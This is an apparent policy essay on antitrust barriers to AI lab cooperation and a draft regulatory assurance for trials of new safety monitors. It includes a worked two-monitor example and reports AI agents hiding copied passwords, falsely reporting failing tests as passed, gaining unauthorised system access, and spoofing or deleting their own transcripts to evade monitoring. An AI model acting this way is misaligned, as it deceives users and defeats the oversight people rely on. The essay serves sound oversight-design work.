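In early 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into whether to replace the 2000 guidelines. Several groups asked in the public consultation for guidance on AI safety, including RAND, a research organisation, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally favours less regulation. Some wanted explicit protection for safety work. In his March article, Felstead proposed that new guidelines include safe harbours for safety research, and that Congress amend the joint-venture statute to allow temporary limits on output when a lab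 discovers a specific danger.

The government's early signals were mixed. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. That same month, Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted to make sure that AI companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

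In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs improve their models more slowly. He set out three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, which was to give outside evaluators continuous access to its work. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and in the third, governments would coordinate worldwide. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and needed government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

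Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, and asked for triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. According to the plaintiffs, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements and press reports. It contains no leaked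 emails and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' view that the slowdown made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Courts generally allow such joint lobbying by competitors, even when the law they want would limit competition.

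The plaintiffs also argue that asking for a waiver showed the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and that going ahead without one showed intent. A bank that is refused a no-action letter has a similar problem.

The companies can reasonably answer that saying a slowdown would be good is not the same as agreeing to slow down, and that working together on safety for several weeks does not necessarily involve limits on progress. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that customers lost something as a result. No court appears to have ruled on this by early December.

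In the same month, Ferguson, who had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, questioned whether AI companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he was suspicious because the same companies were also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree on limits themselves.

The administration replied more bluntly in October, calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by leading companies to protect themselves from competitors. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for something narrower, so either the companies broadened their request or the two sides described it differently.

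In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or business review letters. The panel was small and not a random sample, though the Chamber chose it from across the political spectrum. The experts were still asking for guidance more than six months after the agencies began their inquiry.

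### Is existing law enough?

Arguably, the most useful everyday cooperation between labs already carries little antitrust risk. Labs can publish their tests, let an independent body compare models, or exchange methods without discussing release dates. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that labs have more room to cooperate than the waiver debate suggests. One of the Chamber's experts recommended a standard-setting organisation, but another warned that companies have a long history of agreeing anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

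There is also good reason to be suspicious of the companies asking. Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leading lab may sincerely fear its technology and still profit if rivals cannot overtake it. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

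The opposing case is that a lab's lawyer has more reason to refuse cooperation than to approve it. Wrongly approving it may expose the company to triple damages, class actions and claims by state attorneys general, while refusing it means missing some safety benefit that nobody will ever measure. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in a 2024 analysis that without guidance or a safe harbour, labs' lawyers were unlikely to allow much cooperation between ordinary employees. Smaller labs have fewer lawyers and are often outside the industry forum, so legal uncertainty probably affects them more.

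The evidence that fear of antitrust law blocks cooperation is weak, though better than the evidence that labs fear state fines. Some of it comes from off-the-record remarks by employees, and some from groups campaigning for an exemption. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep secrets from each other. OpenAI's decision not to wait for an exemption suggests that its lawyers did not make the final decision. However, the lawsuit came within days, which may make other labs' lawyers more cautious.

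Written guidance would probably be enough for joint tests and shared methods, where the law is already fairly favourable and lawyers mainly need something to cite. It would not be enough for a pause, because the agencies cannot stop customers or states from suing. The Chamber's experts may be right that a special exemption would invite abuse, but a business review letter would leave the labs open to the same kind of lawsuit as now.

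Congress could avoid the problem by ordering labs to stop at a specified level of danger. Felstead points out that a company obeying a legal requirement is plainly not conspiring with its competitors. Such a law would also bind labs that would not join a voluntary pause, and the government would decide when the pause ended. The pending federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models would achieve part of this without an agreement between labs.

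## What would a workable assurance for an AI lab say?

No American authority appears to have promised an AI lab that it won't be penalised for what a trial of a new safety technique reveals. A workable promise would probably protect little more than the comparison between the old technique and the new one. It is easiest to draft with a particular trial in mind.

### A month with two monitors

Suppose a lab's coding agents complete a million sessions in a month. The existing monitor, which is the baseline control, reads everything the agents write, including their reasoning, and flags 400 sessions. A new monitor that reads the model's internal activity runs in parallel and flags 520. Staff review every flagged session and find 90 real problems that the existing monitor missed.

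| Flagged by | Sessions | Real problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 260 | 175 | 85 |
| Old monitor only | 140 | 25 | 115 |
| New monitor only | 260 | 90 | 170 |
| Total | 660 | 290 | 370 |

The old monitor found 200 of the 290 known problems, or 69 percent, and the new one found 265, or 91 percent. About half of each monitor's flags were false alarms.

Both monitors will have missed some problems. The new one caught 175 of the old one's 200, or 87.5 percent. If the 265 problems it found were the same share of all problems, the total would be about 303. The two monitors found 290 between them, so about 13 would still be hidden. That estimate is probably too low, because an agent that hides something well may evade both monitors. Staff could also read unflagged sessions at random, but if they read 10,000 and found nothing, they could only be 95 percent confident that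 fewer than about 300 problems remained in the rest, which is more than the two monitors found together.

Real detectors raise many more false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. It catches 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so the invented lab must have a second automated check that removes most of them before staff see them. Anthropic uses the method alongside other detection methods, and it has found large-scale misuse that they missed.

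Monitors that read internal activity are newer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn another model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into a readable description. A second model then tries to recreate the numbers from the description. Training rewards both for a close match but does not directly reward descriptions for being true. Even so, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

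Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is also worried about the older method of reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The invented lab therefore has good reason to run both monitors, since the old one may be getting worse and the new one isn't ready to replace it.

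### A draft in ten clauses

*Clause 1. The promise covers trials of any technique meant to detect or prevent dangerous behaviour or misuse, on models the lab names in advance. The lab may add a new version of a model by giving notice.*

If the authority protected only approved techniques, labs would have little reason to test anything else, just as a guideline safe harbour would discourage Jane's better treatment. The notice rule should avoid a dispute like the one over Upstart's changing model. But a lab could call almost any product change a safety trial, including a cheaper misuse filter that blocks less. So before the trial starts, the lab should write down which danger the technique addresses and what result would count as success.

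*Clause 2. The baseline control stays on, with its usual staff, for every model in the trial.*

Bank supervisors require the same of pilots, and USAA's experience shows why. There is also a recent example from OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that if its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

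Some useful tests need a safeguard switched off, because a lab cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. The lab should be able to remove refusals and filters inside an isolated test, but it should still have to monitor the test.

*Clause 3. The authority will not use the trial's results as evidence that the old technique was inadequate.*

This is the main protection. It is firmer than the bank supervisors' promise not to "automatically assume" a deficiency, and closer to the FAA's rule on flight data. The evidence on state audit privilege laws also supports it.

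The drawback is that if the old monitor was negligently bad, the authority could not use the trial to prove it, even though the trial may be the best proof. The authority would need other evidence. It could not cite the 69 percent, but it could cite a memo from the previous year in which staff warned that the monitor was missing obvious cases.

*Clause 4. If the trial reveals a serious danger, the lab must contain it at once, report it within 72 hours and search its records for earlier cases. Within 30 days it must repair the model or restrict its use.*

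Without deadlines, a lab could collect warnings and ignore them, as U.S. Bank did. The NASA and EPA schemes set deadlines, and New York's 72-hour rule for incident reports is the closest precedent for a lab.

Labs would object that half of the new monitor's flags are false alarms and that 72 hours is too short to check them. The 72 hours could instead start when a reviewer confirms the danger. The lab would then have to review its most serious flags within, say, two days, because otherwise it could postpone the deadline by leaving them unreviewed.

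*Clause 5. The promise does not cover harm to outsiders, false statements, recklessness or problems the lab already knew about.*

The FAA and the EPA also exclude the worst conduct. This is difficult for a lab because somebody else decides afterwards what was reckless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access while their cyber safeguards were deliberately turned off. A prosecutor might consider that either reckless or an honest mistake.

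The authority could reduce this uncertainty by listing the isolation checks it would accept as reasonable care. The owners of affected systems could still sue. The same checks should apply to outside testers, including public bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported a separate incident in August from a test in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

*Clause 6. An independent evaluator chooses a random sample of sessions, checks the lab's counts and sees the results of abandoned trials. The lab keeps the records and the tested model until the evaluator has finished.*

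This stops a lab from testing only where it expects good results. The access this requires has some precedent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

But there are few such evaluators, and they often depend on the labs. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator McNerney, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. For this work, METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. It also could not query the main model involved, Henry notes, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The lab therefore has to keep the tested model.

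*Clause 7. The lab publishes the trial's totals within 90 days of its end, including failures, using measures fixed at the start.*

Fixed measures would avoid the problem with the EU's message-scanning reports, which nobody could properly compare.

Publication could also help attackers, and perhaps models, evade the monitor. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that the agents had researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts", and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale spoofing. The lab should publish its counts but give the details of the method only to the evaluator and the authority. Even the counts may help someone who sues the lab, and a regulator cannot prevent that.

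*Clause 8. The promise lasts six months, with one renewal. If the technique succeeds, protection continues until the lab has finished changing over.*

*Clause 9. The authority may withdraw the promise on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the trial becomes dangerous. Work already done within the terms stays protected.*

Clause 8 guards against both a pilot becoming permanent and a lapse like that of the EU's scanning permission. Clause 9 resembles the CFPB's 2025 policy on ending no-action letters. A new administration could still withdraw all of these promises a month after taking office. Only a statute would prevent that, and passing one would probably take longer than completing several trials.

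*Clause 10. The promise binds only the authorities that sign it, and names the main ones that have not.*

An assurance that every authority had to sign might never be issued, but one from California alone would cover only a small part of what a lab fears. It seems reasonable to start with the states whose incident-reporting rules are similar, provided that the lab's lawyers can easily see which authorities have not signed.

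### What the lab does next

Suppose 72 of the 90 newly found problems are minor, such as an agent editing a file its user had told it to leave alone. In 16 others, an agent told its user that a failed software test had passed. In the remaining two, an agent copied passwords it did not need and hid this from staff.

The lab may keep testing throughout. It fixes the 72 minor problems in the ordinary way and includes them in its published totals. It also repairs the cause of the 16 false claims about tests, and the evaluator checks that the repair works. The lab does not need to report either group urgently.

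The two password cases count as a serious danger under clause 4. The lab changes the passwords, checks whether anyone has used them, restricts the agents' access and reports within 72 hours. It also has to decide whether state law requires a separate incident report, because the draft does not replace existing duties.

The lab must then look for earlier cases. If its agents completed 12 million sessions in the previous year and problems were equally common, the old monitor missed about 1,080 of them, including 24 password cases. The draft requires the lab to search only for the password cases. This look-back could cost less than a bank's, since software can reread stored sessions. But the new monitor needs the model's internal activity, which the lab can recompute only if it still has the version of the model that ran the session.

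The new monitor found 90 problems that the old one missed, while the old one found 25 that the new one missed. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, so the lab can be fairly confident after one month that the new monitor finds more. The lab still has to look at the 25 problems the new monitor missed. Suppose 20 of them involve agents deleting log files, which a simple rule in the old monitor always catches. If the lab adds that rule to the new monitor, the combination finds 285 of the 290 known problems.

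The lab should switch off the rest of the old monitor only if the new one also does better on the next model and catches every password case or similar danger that the old one catches. The evaluator should also plant staged sessions in which a model is told to hide something, because the lab knows the right answer for those.

For now, the lab should probably keep both monitors. Anthropic's team does not treat its internal monitors as a primary defence, and running both is affordable. Reviewing the extra 260 flagged sessions at half an hour each takes 130 hours a month, less than one full-time job, although the second monitor also needs computing power. A bank with hundreds of extra alerts to investigate is under more pressure to retire its old system.

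### Where the comparison with banks fails

The law defines which transactions a bank must report, so the bank knows roughly what its monitoring should find. Nobody has settled what an AI monitor should catch. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to are "notoriously difficult" to construct, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Even Zhang and colleagues had to measure their detector against another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Two labs could therefore both report a catch rate of 91 percent and mean different things by it.

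Regulators also have far fewer people to check AI labs than to check banks. Thousands of examiners visit American banks, but the EU's AI Office began enforcement with only 36 evaluation staff. An assurance for banks can rely on examiners to notice if a firm neglects its old controls, but one for labs has to rely much more on outside evaluators and on employees who report problems.

The baseline control also becomes outdated faster at a lab than at a bank, where launderers adapt to the rules, because a lab may replace the model it monitors within weeks. Lindsey notes OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The invented lab's old monitor might catch 69 percent of known problems this month and 50 percent after the next release, even if nobody changes the monitor. Clause 2 therefore isn't enough alone. The lab would also need to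 retest the old monitor on each new model and fix any large drop in the share of problems it catches.

The hardest difference to deal with is how much harm a single failure can do. If a bank misses 20 cases a month, each does limited harm, so counting misses is a fair way to judge its system. A lab's monitor could miss one case that matters more than all the others. Suppose switching off the old monitor saves $500,000 a month but adds a one-in-1,000 chance each month of a $1 billion accident. The expected loss is $1 million a month, twice the saving, yet the lab could go for years without seeing any sign of it. A month of ordinary sessions is too little data to measure a risk that small, and a lab that could not pay for the whole accident might not count all of the loss when deciding whether to switch the monitor off.

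This is a good reason not to let a lab drop its old monitor early, but it doesn't count against the trial itself, because running both monitors adds little danger and may reveal the case that matters.

### Certification in exchange for protection

Most published proposals for AI safe harbours offer a larger bargain, in which a company obtains a safety certificate or publishes information about its product and gets some protection from lawsuits in return.

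California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal to let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Under one version reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer whose model was certified when somebody was injured would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. A court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise. Pillsbury described the protection as an affirmative defence that would not apply to intentional misconduct.

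Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill's voluntary approach but warned lawmakers against prematurely creating expectations about what rules should exist and who certifies that a company is acting in good faith. The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the nonprofit behind it, planned to try again with changes, including to the type of legal protection.

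Business groups still criticised the 2026 version, which would have created a seven-member state commission to set standards. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for so many industries (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The Chamber and other trade groups had earlier opposed a related bill, calling the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". That is a fair objection to relying on certificates now, but the system is unlikely to grow if nobody orders audits.

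The law that California's governor signed in September 2026 includes neither the commission nor the presumption. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Audits are voluntary. The Office of Senator McNerney says the law takes effect on 1 January, but the state has until January 2028 to set its criteria for verification organisations. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

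Dropping the presumption was probably good for safety trials. If the invented lab's model had received a certificate in January, and the June trial had then shown that the old monitor caught only 69 percent of known problems, somebody injured in July could have used that result to overturn the presumption. A certified lab would therefore have had an extra reason not to test further. The law's working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, may be more useful, because they could agree on the common measures that clause 7 needs.

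Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, offers conditional immunity from civil liability for errors in exchange for disclosure (Office of Senator Lummis, *Rise Act Text*). The information to be disclosed includes the hidden instructions a product receives, the documents that guide its training and the guidance for people who rate its answers. VentureBeat called this "transparency as the price of limited liability". It expected industry lobbyists to want more room to redact information, and public-interest groups to want faster disclosure or stricter limits on opting out.

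The bill would do little for a safety trial. A developer can describe a poor safeguard accurately, so publishing the description does not show that anyone has looked for a better one. Broad immunity may also weaken demand for safer products, as the study of medical device patents suggested.

Other lawmakers want to increase liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license verification organisations.

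Congress may not need to offer labs protection to get audits. OpenAI has endorsed a plan for compulsory outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representative Obernolte's office, also included independent audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers would have been audited twice a year, and a federal centre could have referred matters arising from the audits to the Attorney General for enforcement. Under such a law, a lab could no longer keep an embarrassing trial from its auditor, so a promise like clause 3 would matter more to the lab than it does now.
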